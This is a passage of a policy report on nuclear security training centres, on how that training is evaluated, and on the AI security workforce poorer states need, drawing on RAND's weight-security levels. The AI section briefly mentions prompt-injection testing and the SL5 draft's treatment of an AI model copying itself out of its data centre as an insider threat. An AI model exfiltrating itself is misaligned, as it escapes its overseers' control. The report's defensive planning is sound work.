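Pakistan's Centre of Excellence for Nuclear Security at Chakri and Kazakhstan's Nuclear Security Training Center are narrower, judging by their names. The Kazakh centre is part of the Institute of Nuclear Physics near Almaty. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), an intergovernmental organisation, has carried out projects with the Kazakh centre, as ISTC (2021) reported when ISTC became an observer in the NSSC Network. Although Kazakhstan has its own centre, it also sends people to the Japanese programme for instructors.

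| Centre | Owner | Who pays | Opened | Main trainees | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCNEP, India | Department of Atomic Energy | Indian government | 2017 (first phase) | Indian guards and officials; foreign specialists; shares unknown | Security, material accounting, radiation safety, reactors, radioisotopes |
| ISCN, Japan | JAEA | Japanese education and science ministry, by subsidy | 2010 | Officials and instructors from Asia; Japanese staff | Security and non-proliferation; since the merger, also general nuclear training |
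| INSA, South Korea | KINAC | Unknown | 2014 | South Korean staff; specialists from states new to nuclear power | Security, safeguards, trade controls |
| Centre of Excellence for Nuclear Security, Pakistan | A national institution; parent body unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nuclear security |
| Nuclear Security Training Center, Kazakhstan | Institute of Nuclear Physics | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nuclear security |

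### What owners decide

The work of the organisation that owns a centre strongly influences what the centre teaches. India's Department of Atomic Energy works on subjects ranging from reactors to food irradiation, and its five schools cover the same range. INSA teaches security, safeguards and strategic trade controls (restrictions on exports of goods that could help build weapons), all of which are matters for a regulator. JAEA's courses draw on Japan's experience of peaceful nuclear power.

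Foreign trainees have less influence, although some owners consult them. According to JAEA's *Capacity Building Support*, ISCN surveys prospective trainees before it develops a course. Its policy is to give priority to important subjects that several countries in the region need, which makes good use of a limited budget but may leave out a problem that only one country has. At GCNEP, much of the early teaching came from courses that BARC already ran, including a three-week course for paramilitary officers who would train others and a ten-day course for police and forensic officers on preventing the malicious use of radioactive material.

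A national owner also has to pay the running costs. In 2012 Kumar expected GCNEP to start with about 100 staff, initially sharing experts with BARC and other institutes, and grow to 250 or 300. Their salaries are a permanent commitment, but no foreign parliament can cut them. National budgets can also be cut, and a centre that also trains engineers or irradiates food can justify its cost in more ways than one that only trains guards. Security could, however, end up with a smaller share of the staff and classrooms without anyone deciding that it should.

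Most of these countries had reasons of both prestige and need for building a centre, and the two are hard to separate. The evidence of need is strongest for South Korea, whose test site was in use before the first summit. Japan also had nuclear sites to protect, but JAEA is open about the prestige motive. In *人材育成支援事業の取組みと今後について* (2019), a presentation on its training work, JAEA says that Japan needs to take a leading role in strengthening nuclear security worldwide.

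Prestige probably determined the timing and size of India's centre. India needed trained guards and emergency teams, but BARC was already teaching them, and the national courses of 2013 to 2015 took place in Mumbai without the new campus. When someone asked at the 2012 workshop, two and a half years after the announcement, who besides Indians would study at the centre, the answer was that it would take some time to work out who the formal programme's students would be. The IAEA's procedure starts with identifying the users and their needs, so the government had chosen a site and begun spending before completing the first step.

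India also had the diplomatic aim of joining the four groups of states that coordinate export controls, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear trade. The Belfer Center's *India and Nuclear Security Summit* argues that sharing good security practice with other countries would build confidence in India while it sought membership. A centre open to foreigners is a convenient way to show such practice. Such centres had also become a common kind of pledge. By the 2016 summit, over 40 participating countries reported training, centres of excellence or exercises, according to the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016* (2016).

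The pursuit of prestige can still produce useful results. Without the summits, India might have kept its security courses in Mumbai and admitted fewer foreigners. But a government gets most of the credit for promising a centre and opening it, and much less for repeatedly running national courses for guards. That may be why it is easier to find records of GCNEP's inauguration ceremonies than of the people it has trained.

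### Dividing the work in Asia

China, Japan and South Korea created centres within a few hours' flight of each other, and all three offered to train people from the rest of Asia. If each specialised in different subjects, a country such as Vietnam could send guards to one centre and customs officers to another, and no centre would need to buy every kind of equipment. The three countries set up an Asian regional group within the NSSC Network to coordinate their work.

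Each centre has some strengths of its own. Beijing has an environmental laboratory, INSA teaches trade controls, and Japan promised at the 2012 and 2014 summits to do more research on nuclear forensics and detection. But these specialities supplement a common core that includes physical protection, which all three centres and GCNEP teach. The NNSA's help with that subject in Japan, China and India spread similar methods across the region, but also made it easier for each country to offer the same course.

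Some of this overlap is sensible. If South Korea relied on China to train the guards at its power plants, they would have to learn in another language and might reveal how their sites are protected. India and Pakistan, nuclear-armed states that have fought several wars, have even more reason to train their guards separately. Specialisation therefore makes most sense for courses aimed at third countries and for expensive laboratories.

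Rivalry makes coordination difficult even within the regional group. Japan wants to lead in nuclear security, India's Department of Atomic Energy presents GCNEP as part of India's role as a "global leader" in nuclear research and training, and China displayed its centre prominently at the 2016 summit. A government that wants to be seen as a leader has little reason to send foreign trainees to a neighbour's centre, or to close a course because the neighbour teaches it better, and the regional group has no authority to make it do either.

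The centres still cooperate. JAEA listed South Korea and China among ISCN's partners in 2015, and managers from the region meet through the NSSC Network. But the division of subjects was still under discussion a decade after INSA, the academy in Daejeon, opened. In October 2024, Han and Lee, who both work there, discussed the academy's "strategic specialization" in *Global Capacity Building Program in Nuclear Nonproliferation and Security*.

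## Whether the centres produce staff who stay and security that improves

A government can easily count its centre's courses and graduates, but finding out whether the graduates still work in security, or whether theft has become harder, takes much more effort. The IAEA, WINS and the European Union have published evaluations of nuclear security training or of similar programmes. Most of these rely on what trainees and officials say about the training.

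### Four levels of evidence

The IAEA evaluates courses at four levels, which come from the American training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick. They are, in order, trainees' reactions, their learning, their behaviour at work and the results for their organisation. The same levels can also be used to sort the evidence about a whole centre. Battistella (2016), in *Applying the Kirkpatrick Model for Nuclear Security Training*, applied them to the professional certificates of WINS, where Battistella worked.

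If a course for alarm operators at a power plant succeeds at the first level, the operators say they found it useful. At the second, they can tell an intruder from a fox on recorded footage. At the third, a supervisor notices some months later that they check each alarm instead of silencing it. At the fourth, the plant's guards reach mock intruders sooner than they did before the course.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Operators may enjoy a course that teaches them little, or learn to check every alarm but be unable to do so at work because one person has to watch 60 screens. Even if they check every alarm, the guards may still arrive late because their vehicle won't start. Results at the lower levels can still help explain a failure. If the operators can't recognise an intruder at the end of the course, managers can look at the training before they check the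 vehicle.

None of the four levels covers how long people stay, so a centre could do well on all of them this year and have few of its trainees still in post five years later.

### What trainees report

The IAEA surveys participants after each of its courses, workshops and schools. In 2024 they gave 129 events an average rating of 4.74 on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The averages for the two previous years were 4.75 and 4.76. These steady ratings suggest that the agency runs its events competently, but they are little help in deciding which courses to improve or drop. Participants may also feel obliged to give high ratings when someone else has paid for them to travel abroad.

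WINS requires an exam for its certificate, which provides evidence of learning, but a candidate who passes may have known much of the material beforehand. To measure what a course adds, an instructor has to test people before it as well as after. If a class averages 55 per cent on the first morning and 80 per cent on the last, it has probably learned something.

For the third level, the IAEA surveyed participants in 2024, six months after its training events, which reached about 2,800 people. The agency concluded that participants could use the training in their jobs and that hands-on practice had added value compared with lectures. Its summary of the survey gives no response rate or percentages, so it is unclear how many responses support these conclusions.

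The IAEA found that 97.6 per cent of participants in its computer security courses had applied the knowledge or intended to, and that 52.4 per cent had worked on updating or developing security, contingency or emergency plans. The second figure is more useful because it describes work people have done, which others could check. For example, some participants had drafted inspection manuals or updated regulations.

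The first figure combines action with intention, and people seem to say yes to this question very readily. Six months after a large nuclear security conference in May 2024, the IAEA asked participants in the scientific and technical sessions a similar question. Of those who replied, 74.5 per cent said that they had applied or intended to apply what they had learned, even though listening to conference papers is not training for a particular job. Only 41 per cent replied, so about 31 per cent of all participants gave that answer. Those who did not reply may have found the sessions just as useful, or may have forgotten them.

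WINS started a similar survey in December 2015. According to Battistella, all the respondents thought that the certification programme was relevant to improving competence and that the certificate was valuable for their careers. Most also said that it had benefited their careers immediately and helped them to work more efficiently. The published summary doesn't say how many people answered. WINS was also evaluating its own programme by asking people who had put time into earning the certificate. Their employers might have given a more useful opinion, since they could compare certified staff with uncertified staff.

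### The European Union's centres

The most detailed outside evaluation concerns a European programme that covers much more than nuclear security. In May 2010 the EU launched its Centres of Excellence for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The centres are networks of non-EU countries rather than training campuses. The countries form national teams of officials, work together through eight regional secretariats and propose projects for the EU to fund. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, a network of think tanks, calls this method "bottom-up" because the countries assess their own needs and the EU then supplies matching expertise. The budget was €109 million for 2009–2013 and €130 million for 2014–2020.

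The European Court of Auditors (2014) examined how the programme was set up and concluded that it could help reduce the risks. Its second audit, *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018), examined whether the programme had done so. Between February and October 2017, the auditors studied documents and visited Georgia, Jordan and Lebanon, where they interviewed people including 15 project beneficiaries and three contractors. They also sent questions to 61 recipients, including secretariats, national officials and EU delegations, and received 41 replies, but they did not test any trainees.

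The auditors found that most partner countries now had a national team, which brought together ministries that had to cooperate in an emergency. Projects had delivered all or some of their planned results. The countries particularly valued field exercises and tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary incident. Zambia had revised its counter-terrorism law, which led to a national centre whose duties include detecting and responding to CBRN risks.

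The audit concluded that the programme had contributed to reducing the threats. But the auditors found it "impossible to assess the results in terms of improved capacities", because neither the programme nor its projects had clear objectives or suitable measures of success. The two findings are compatible if "contributed" means that countries gained teams, plans and equipment they had lacked. Nobody had measured a fall in the risk itself. The Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors published Special Report* (2018) welcomed the audit and repeated its description of the programme as one of the main tools against such threats, but that description concerns the programme's importance more than its results.

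The European Commission's own evaluations were of little help to the auditors. Its Joint Research Centre was responsible for the evaluations, which were based entirely on documents, and a third remained unfinished because too many project papers were missing. Final evaluations appeared on average 19 months after a project's final report, and mid-term evaluations appeared when the project was almost over, often too late to act on their advice. Outside experts also visited projects to check results, but they had completed only six reports for 60 projects.

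Only a handful of training activities, including train-the-trainer courses, continued after their project ended. Most projects were standalone and had no plan for the longer term. Many countries lacked even basic equipment, so some of the training was too advanced for what they had.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of CBRN risk mitigation interventions* (2025) examined eight projects from 2015 to 2023, drawing on 11 field missions covering 13 countries and more than 75 interviews. It found that practical training, contacts between officials and help with regulations had improved cooperation between agencies and produced written procedures. The results lasted best where countries had made them part of national systems and budgets. Staff turnover, problems maintaining equipment and the failure to include the training in regular curricula made the results less likely to last.

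Interviews can establish that an agency has a new procedure, and often that its staff use it, but they can't easily show how much better the staff would perform in a real incident. The EU evidence also applies only indirectly to nuclear security centres. Of the 66 projects the auditors listed, seven dealt solely with nuclear and radiological material, while others covered subjects such as disease outbreaks and chemical waste. The evidence is stronger for short, foreign-funded training projects than for a national institution with its own instructors.

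| Evidence | Sample | Highest level reached | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA course ratings, 2024 | 129 events | Reaction | Ratings hardly vary from year to year |
| WINS exams | 326 certifications in 2025 | Learning | A pass may reflect earlier knowledge |
| IAEA six-month survey, 2024 | About 2,800 participants reached | Behaviour, by their own account | No response rate in the summary |
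| IAEA computer security assessment | Number not given | Behaviour, by their own account | Combines use with intention |
| Battistella | Number not given | Behaviour, by their own account | WINS surveyed its own customers |
| European Court of Auditors, 2018 | Three countries visited; 41 of 61 replies | Changes in organisations | Projects lacked measurable objectives |
| European Commission, 2025 | Eight projects; over 75 interviews | Changes in organisations | Relies heavily on interviews |

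New laws, teams and procedures may lead to the fourth level, but they do not by themselves prove that performance has improved. A government would learn much more from two figures that these findings lack: the share of trainees still in a security job after, say, three years, and their organisations' results in a realistic exercise before and after the training.

### Why it matters who stays

A simple model shows how much depends on staff turnover. Suppose a centre trains T new people a year, and a share a of the trained workforce leaves each year. If N is the number of trained people in post, then:

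*N next year = N × (1 − a) + T*

The workforce stops growing when the number leaving, a × N, equals the number arriving, T. This happens when:

*N = T / a*

A centre that trains 40 people a year will therefore sustain a workforce of 200 if 20 per cent leave each year, and 400 if 10 per cent leave. The table shows how a workforce grows from zero towards those figures.

| Years of training | People trained so far | In post if 20% leave each year | In post if 10% leave each year |
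|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 200 | 134 | 164 |
| 10 | 400 | 179 | 261 |
| 20 | 800 | 198 | 351 |
| Long run | Still rising | 200 | 400 |

After 20 years the centre has produced 800 graduates in either case, but with the higher turnover fewer than 200 of them are still in post. The difference is much smaller after five years, so a donor whose project ends then may leave before the effect of turnover becomes obvious.

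Training 80 people a year instead of 40 would also produce a workforce of 400 at the higher rate of loss. If each training place cost an illustrative €5,000, keeping 400 people in post would cost €400,000 a year in training if 20 per cent left, and €200,000 if 10 per cent left. The saving of €500 a year for each person in post would not pay for much of a salary increase, although experienced staff are worth more than the cost of replacing them.

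In the model, if a centre closes and nobody new arrives, a workforce of 200 that loses 20 per cent a year falls to about 66 in five years. A workforce of 400 that loses 10 per cent a year still has about 236. Good retention gives a government more time to find another way of training people.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Skills fade.** It counts someone who took a course nine years ago and has never practised since as fully trained.
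- **People don't all leave at the same rate.** If many newcomers resign in their first year, the centre will keep replacing beginners while a core of older staff stays.
- **A departure isn't always a loss to the country.** A guard who joins the nuclear regulator may be more useful there.
- **The number of posts has a limit.** A country with 150 security jobs can't employ 400 trained people, however few of them leave.
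- **Training can change the rate of loss.** WINS's respondents valued their certificates partly because they helped their careers, and a better career may mean working for someone else.

Retention is difficult even for rich countries. The NNSA, which equipped the Beijing centre, could do more to recruit and retain its federal staff, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two studies since 2018 had concluded that the agency needed more of these staff. A poorer state that can't match the salaries of a power company or a foreign employer is likely to find retention even harder.

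### Criticisms of training assistance

Critics of training assistance object first to measuring success by attendance. Donors need attendance figures to confirm that a course took place and that people came, but the figures are misleading when officials use them as evidence of better security. The Court of Auditors asked the Commission to define specific objectives and outcome measures by the end of 2019. The Commission accepted all the auditors' recommendations and replied that it was already improving its indicators. Its 2025 evaluation, which looked closely at whether results had lasted, suggests some progress.

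Attendance totals also don't show how often the same people return. If a quarter of the 40 places each year go to people who are already trained, only 30 people are newly trained, and at 20 per cent annual turnover the trained workforce settles at 150 instead of 200. This can happen when an official keeps nominating the same few colleagues. But repeat attendance is often sensible, because a future instructor should take an advanced course after a basic one and skills that fade need refreshing. A centre can distinguish useful repeat attendance from poor nomination only if it records attendees' names and jobs as well as the number of places filled.

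Duplication is another common complaint. The auditors found that several EU projects had repeated introductory CBRN training without reusing similar material from earlier projects. The contractors relied on a shared web portal to learn from earlier projects, but it was incomplete and had no inventory of what those projects had produced. The Commission was already studying a replacement for its portal when it replied to the auditors. It makes sense to teach the same introduction to new people, but paying someone to write it again is usually wasteful. The IAEA recommends that national authorities share curricula and teaching methods with each other, and with other states where possible.

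The 2025 evaluation confirms that turnover of trained staff, through departures or transfers, threatened the projects' results. But an officer who moves every few years has less time to build a corrupt relationship with smugglers and learns more of the service's work. A service that wants to keep rotating its officers can move them between posts that need the same training.

The programme's bottom-up method relies on countries to ask for help, and those that ask may not be the ones where it would reduce the risk most. The Commission funded proposals first come, first served, and regions that posed the most direct risks to the EU received 43 per cent of project money. Between the two audits, the number of partner countries rose from 43 to 58 while the average annual budget fell from about €22 million to €19 million, or from roughly €510,000 to €330,000 per country. By October 2017, only 26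 of the 58 countries had finished the needs questionnaire and only 18 had an action plan, both steps meant to establish what they needed. Countries waiting for a workshop to help with either step had waited 19 months on average.

The Commission disagreed with the criticism about risk, arguing that the programme would lose credibility if it forced projects on countries that had joined voluntarily, and that distance did not protect Europe from diseases such as Ebola. Both points are reasonable, especially for biological risks, but they are less convincing for the security of a particular radioactive source. A donor can find out how dangerous the source is and how well its owner protects it before deciding where to spend the money.

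Perhaps the most serious criticism is that activity stops once a sponsor loses interest. The auditors found that little training outlasted its project, which supports this. The EU has remained interested, and its programme had 63 partner countries after 15 years, according to the EU Global Threats programme's *EU CBRN CoE marks 15 years with forward-looking anniversary conference in Brussels* (2025). The Global Threats programme also has a project that uses exercises to strengthen skills people acquired in earlier projects. This addresses one-off training but leaves the countries dependent on the same sponsor.

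A better answer is for the country to take over the course. According to the news site EU Reporter, countries in the Western Balkans are integrating an EU-funded CBRN training programme into their national systems. If their academies then teach it to new recruits at their own expense, the programme will outlast its foreign funding, which such projects usually don't. The Beijing centre has continued for years without an American operating budget, but China could always afford to run it. It would be more impressive if a centre in a poor country kept up its courses for several years after the foreign money ended.

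### Why better security is hard to attribute to training

Even with a good evaluation, it would be hard to connect training with fewer thefts, because thefts are rare. Of the 147 incidents that states reported to the IAEA database for 2024, only 20 were thefts, and 18 of those involved low-risk sources from industry. A typical country can therefore go for years without a theft even if its guards are bad.

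Suppose a country has had one theft every five years on average. If the thefts occur independently and nothing changes, it has about a 14 per cent chance of going ten years without one. If training halves the risk, the chance rises to about 37 per cent. Ten years without a theft are more likely after successful training, but they could easily be luck. If nothing improved, the chance of having no thefts would fall to 5 per cent only after 15 years, and by then most of the people the country first trained would probably have left.

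Better training can increase the number of reported incidents even as security improves. Customs officers who know how to use a detector will find material that others would have missed, and a hospital with proper records will notice a missing radioactive source sooner.

Exercises give quicker results than waiting for a real theft. A government can send a hidden radioactive source through a border post or have a team try to break into a site, then repeat the test after the training. But it has good reason to keep the results secret, because smugglers could use a published list of failures to choose a border post. The people who know most about whether the training works may therefore be unable to say so in public. Outside researchers have only what governments choose to disclose, which is more likely to be favourable.

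Other changes often coincide with the training, as new laws and regulations did in China. Countries that ask for help may also care more about security than those that don't, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate what the training achieved.

A border service could deal with much of this by training its posts in two stages. It would choose half of them at random to go first and test all of them with hidden sources before and after that stage. Suppose the trained posts improve from finding 60 per cent of the sources to finding 80 per cent, while the others improve from 60 to 72 per cent because every post received new monitors. The training then accounts for 8 percentage points of the improvement, and the other 12 would have happened without it. The service can train the second half after the final test.

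With only 100 tests in each group before the training and another 100 after it, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 8 points. To tell a difference of that size from chance with reasonable confidence, the service would need more than 500 tests in each group both before and after, or over 2,000 in all. Few services could run that many, but several countries that teach the same course could run the tests in the same way and combine their results. They could then publish the overall difference without revealing which posts had failed.

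## The AI security staff poorer states need and the training open to them

The IAEA's method for designing a nuclear security course starts from an existing job, such as screening lorries at a border. Few jobs in AI security are as clearly defined. The people who do the work often have other titles, such as network engineer or data-centre manager, and in many poorer states the posts do not exist. A government therefore has to decide what AI security staff would do before it can work out how many it lacks.

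### Seven kinds of job

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the usual starting point and describes how AI companies could stop thieves from copying their models. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and grouped protective measures into five levels of increasing strength.

Each measure needs somebody to carry it out, so the measures also describe a workforce. They cover all of the following jobs except regulation, which RAND left out because it dealt only with what AI organisations can do for themselves:

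- Network defenders install software updates, limit what each account can open and look for intruders.
- Data-centre security staff control who enters the building, search it for unauthorised devices and check the hardware.
- Vetting officers decide whom to trust with sensitive access and watch for employees who misuse it.
- Weight custodians keep track of every copy of a model's weights, the numbers that let whoever copies them run the model, and control which software may read them.
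- AI testers try to make a model misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in a document it has to summarise.
- Incident responders work out what an intruder did, shut the intruder out and restore the system.
- Regulators set security rules for organisations that run AI and check whether they follow them.

Only the weight custodians and AI testers do work that is specific to AI. The others need much the same skills as the security staff of a bank or a telephone company. RAND's experts disagreed about many things, but they overwhelmingly agreed that sound ordinary security is important, since it lets staff see and control what happens on their network. A country with hardly any network defenders would probably gain more from training more of them than from a course on model weights.

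### Five levels of protection

RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop. An organisation at one level must also carry out the measures of every level below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it asks of staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic incident response; security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack at random | Qualified staff available at all times; outside reviews |
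| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A programme against insider threats; frequent searches of the premises |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Experience of dealing with intelligence agencies; tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters; protection for key individuals |

The step from SL2 to SL3 changes the work most for an ordinary organisation. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. To reach SL3, the organisation also has to watch its own employees, so it needs vetting officers and custodians as well as network defenders.

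The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. For example, some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. Teachers of the lower levels can therefore be more confident about what to teach. Those levels also cover most of what a ministry or hospital needs, though they do not cover insider threats.

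One SL4 measure, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, shows how equipment can make the staff's job easier. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy them in about five and a half hours, perhaps overnight. If the hardware allows only one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days. Someone still has to notice the unusual traffic, but a small team that works office hours has a reasonable chance of doing so.

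### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 RAND thought Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the participants include AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, assumes an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

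The draft makes vetting a much larger job. It divides employees into five tiers by what they can reach. Those in the lowest tier go through basic checks, while those in the top two are also interviewed, as are their references. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and even they must follow a two-person rule. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can do enough of this vetting alone and think they may need the government's help. In a poorer state that help may be weak, since a vetting officer can learn little from incomplete police or employment records.

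RAND considered only the theft of weights, whereas the task force's draft also covers tampering with a model and loss of access to it, and extends protection to the research and software behind it. The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider, but leaves specific measures against this for later editions.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the know-how that makes AI systems better. It identifies 44 ways an attacker might obtain this know-how, and says it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND points out that know-how sits in documents, messages and people's heads as well as in files that a custodian can lock up. Protecting it therefore depends more on vetting and on what employees say to outsiders.

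Leading companies also need to improve their security. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts it at roughly SL3, though this rating is one writer's judgement. The article also describes a breach reported in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. The breach shows why vetting has to include suppliers.

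Attackers have also improved. In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reported that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws by itself. The Forum represents AI developers, who may like to advertise their models' abilities, but the result still matters for countries that will never build such a model. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers who have few resources. If so, a ministry that once faced mostly clumsy attacks will need better network defenders just to stay as safe as it was.

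Much of the recent work on AI security assumes that the company has a powerful state's support. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wants the United States to run a national programme to reach SL5. *After Mythos*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes that the National Security Agency help AI developers and data centres detect threats. Few poorer states have an agency with comparable skills, and they can't create one by sending people on courses.

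### Three different needs

A country may need AI security staff to guard frontier weights, to guard its own models and data centres, or to supervise how government and industry use AI. These jobs require different people and different numbers of them.

Very few poorer states need to guard the weights of frontier models, the most capable ones, because American and Chinese companies develop almost all of them. RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them for anyone to download. A poorer state might still host secret weights if a foreign company ran its model in a local data centre. The company would probably bring its own custodians and rely on the host country for guards, police and perhaps background checks.

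Many more countries need to guard locally hosted systems. For example, a health ministry might download a published model, train it further on patients' records and run it on its own servers. The original weights are already public, but a stolen copy of the retrained model may reveal details about patients. An attacker could also alter the model so that it gives dangerous advice, or use the ministry's costly chips for something else. The ministry would therefore need network defenders, data-centre security staff, incident responders and probably a part-time custodian. RAND's lower security levels suit the ministry fairly well, because one of the five settings RAND says need protection is a customer's own premises, where the customer runs a developer's model. The levels cover tampering less completely, since RAND left it aside.

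Every country that uses AI needs people to supervise its use, even if it has no data centre. For example, a tax office may buy a chatbot from abroad and connect it to taxpayers' files. Somebody has to ask the supplier where the data goes, test whether a stranger can trick the chatbot into revealing another person's return, and have the authority to switch it off. This is work for AI testers, regulators and well-informed purchasing officers. It takes fewer people than guarding a data centre around the clock, but they need to understand law and government as well as computers.

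Many organisations skip even the basic step of assessing an AI tool's security before using it. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey, 39 per cent of organisations that called their resilience to cyberattacks insufficient made such an assessment, compared with 83 per cent of those that called themselves highly resilient.

### What international agreements would require

Of these needs, supervision comes closest to being required by an existing treaty. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can also join. Each party must manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have a body with the expertise and resources to oversee compliance. A poorer state that joined would need regulators and AI testers, but the convention doesn't require any particular level of security for model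 weights, and it exempts national security.

Proposals to limit AI development would require closer oversight of data centres. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, published a draft agreement under which governments would gather all but small clusters of advanced AI chips into declared sites and let inspectors monitor them. A country with one such site would have to know what was in it, control access and work with the inspectors. A country without such chips would still need officials who could find out whether anyone had imported any.

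Neither text would require a country without frontier models to train custodians for such models. Donors who want to help poorer states prepare for a treaty could usefully offer training in supervision for the convention, or in data-centre security for the draft.

### How many people one post takes

RAND's SL2 calls for the "constant availability of qualified personnel". A year has 8,760 hours, and if a full-time employee works 1,700 of them after holidays, illness and training, filling one post around the clock takes 8,760 ÷ 1,700, or about five people. A data centre that always needs a network defender, an incident responder and a security officer has to fill 26,280 hours a year, which takes about sixteen people.

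These sixteen people staff three posts and don't include a manager, a vetting officer or anyone to test the AI systems. At an illustrative $30,000 each, they would cost $480,000 a year, far more than most training courses. If a fifth of them left each year, the retention model for nuclear centres implies that the employer would need about three trained replacements annually.

An employer can reduce the number of staff it needs by having people on call instead of at a desk. A small ministry, for example, might have one incident responder ready to answer the phone at night. This works if software raises the alarm reliably and the response can wait half an hour. Ministries can also share a team. Three ministries with separate teams of 16 would employ 48 people, and most of those on night duty might have nothing to do for much of the shift.

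Stricter security requires still more staff. Under a two-person rule like the one in the SL5 draft, a post in a sensitive room needs 17,520 hours of work a year, or just over ten employees. Poorer states therefore have good reason to decide what level of protection a system needs before recruiting.

### Figures on the shortage

There is no reliable count of the AI security staff that poorer states lack. The best recent surveys cover cybersecurity in general, so respondents who report a shortage of security staff may mean people for basic work such as managing passwords.

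*Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), published by the World Economic Forum with the consultancy Accenture, reports that 65 per cent of organisations in Latin America and the Caribbean and 63 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa lacked people and skills critical to their cybersecurity objectives. These were the highest shares of any region. Across all regions, 57 per cent of public-sector organisations named a shortage of cybersecurity skills among their greatest challenges, which suggests that governments have particular difficulty.

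The survey ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025. After removing unqualified respondents, the researchers had 804 from 92 countries, or about nine per country. Over two thirds were senior executives. The published method doesn't include the number from each region. If 60 came from sub-Saharan Africa, that region's figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, even with a random sample. The two-point difference between the regions is therefore too small to be meaningful, although both may well have a serious shortage.

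ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) has a much larger sample of 16,029 cybersecurity workers, but it is much less representative of poorer countries. Americans made up 34 per cent of respondents, while Nigeria, South Africa and the Philippines each supplied about 1 per cent, or roughly 160 people per country. The survey dates are slightly uncertain, since the study gives July and August 2025 and ISC2's press release (2025) gives May and June.

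In that survey, 59 per cent of respondents reported critical or significant skills needs in their teams, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. AI was the skill they most often lacked, at 41 per cent. This is the closest figure in either survey to a measure of AI security skills, but it is only a rough guide, because a team may lack people who can use AI to sort alarms, which is a different skill from protecting an AI system.

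Both sponsors have some interest in the subject. ISC2 sells professional certificates, so it benefits when employers worry about skills. The partners of the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity centre include Fortinet, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. The answers may still be true, and ISC2 dropped its well-known estimate of the worldwide "workforce gap" in 2025 because respondents now worried more about skills than staff numbers.

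Neither survey shows how the shortage varies with national income. Regional averages are a weak substitute because Latin America and the Caribbean, for example, includes both Chile and the much poorer Haiti. Forty-six per cent of small organisations named a lack of skills among their greatest challenges, compared with 29 per cent of large ones. Most organisations in many poor countries are small by international standards, so the shortage there could be worse than the regional averages suggest.

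### Missing skills, missing posts and emigration

An organisation can be short of staff because nobody has the skills, it has no money for the post, or previous staff have left. Training directly solves only the first problem. ISC2 asked respondents what caused skills shortages and let them give more than one answer.

| Cause | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| They can't find people with the skills | 30% |
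| They have no budget to hire enough people | 29% |
| They struggle to keep people with skills in demand | 23% |
| Their IT department adopts technology before anyone can secure it | 21% |
| They can find the people but can't afford them | 10% |

A lack of money was about as common an explanation for shortages as a lack of candidates. ASIS International, an association of security managers, reports that a year earlier, in ISC2's 2024 survey, a lack of budget had replaced a lack of talent as the main reason, with 39 per cent of respondents citing it. Most respondents work in richer countries. Public budgets in poorer countries are usually tighter, so unfunded posts are probably at least as common there, though ISC2's samples are too small to confirm this.

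A government can separate the three causes by checking its own records. Suppose a communications ministry calculates that it needs sixteen people, but the finance ministry has approved only seven posts, and five of them are filled. The communications ministry is eleven people short because nine posts are unfunded and two are vacant. Training could supply candidates for the two vacancies, but if the ministry trained eleven people, nine would have to look for work elsewhere. If the vacancies arose because two engineers moved to Dubai, new graduates may soon follow them unless the ministry changes the pay or the work.

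Emigration is the hardest of the three to measure. ISC2's 23 per cent covers anyone who is hard to keep, whether they leave for a local competitor or a job abroad. An engineer can also leave the national workforce without emigrating, by working remotely for a foreign company. The country then keeps a taxpayer and perhaps a future teacher, but the ministry loses a network defender.

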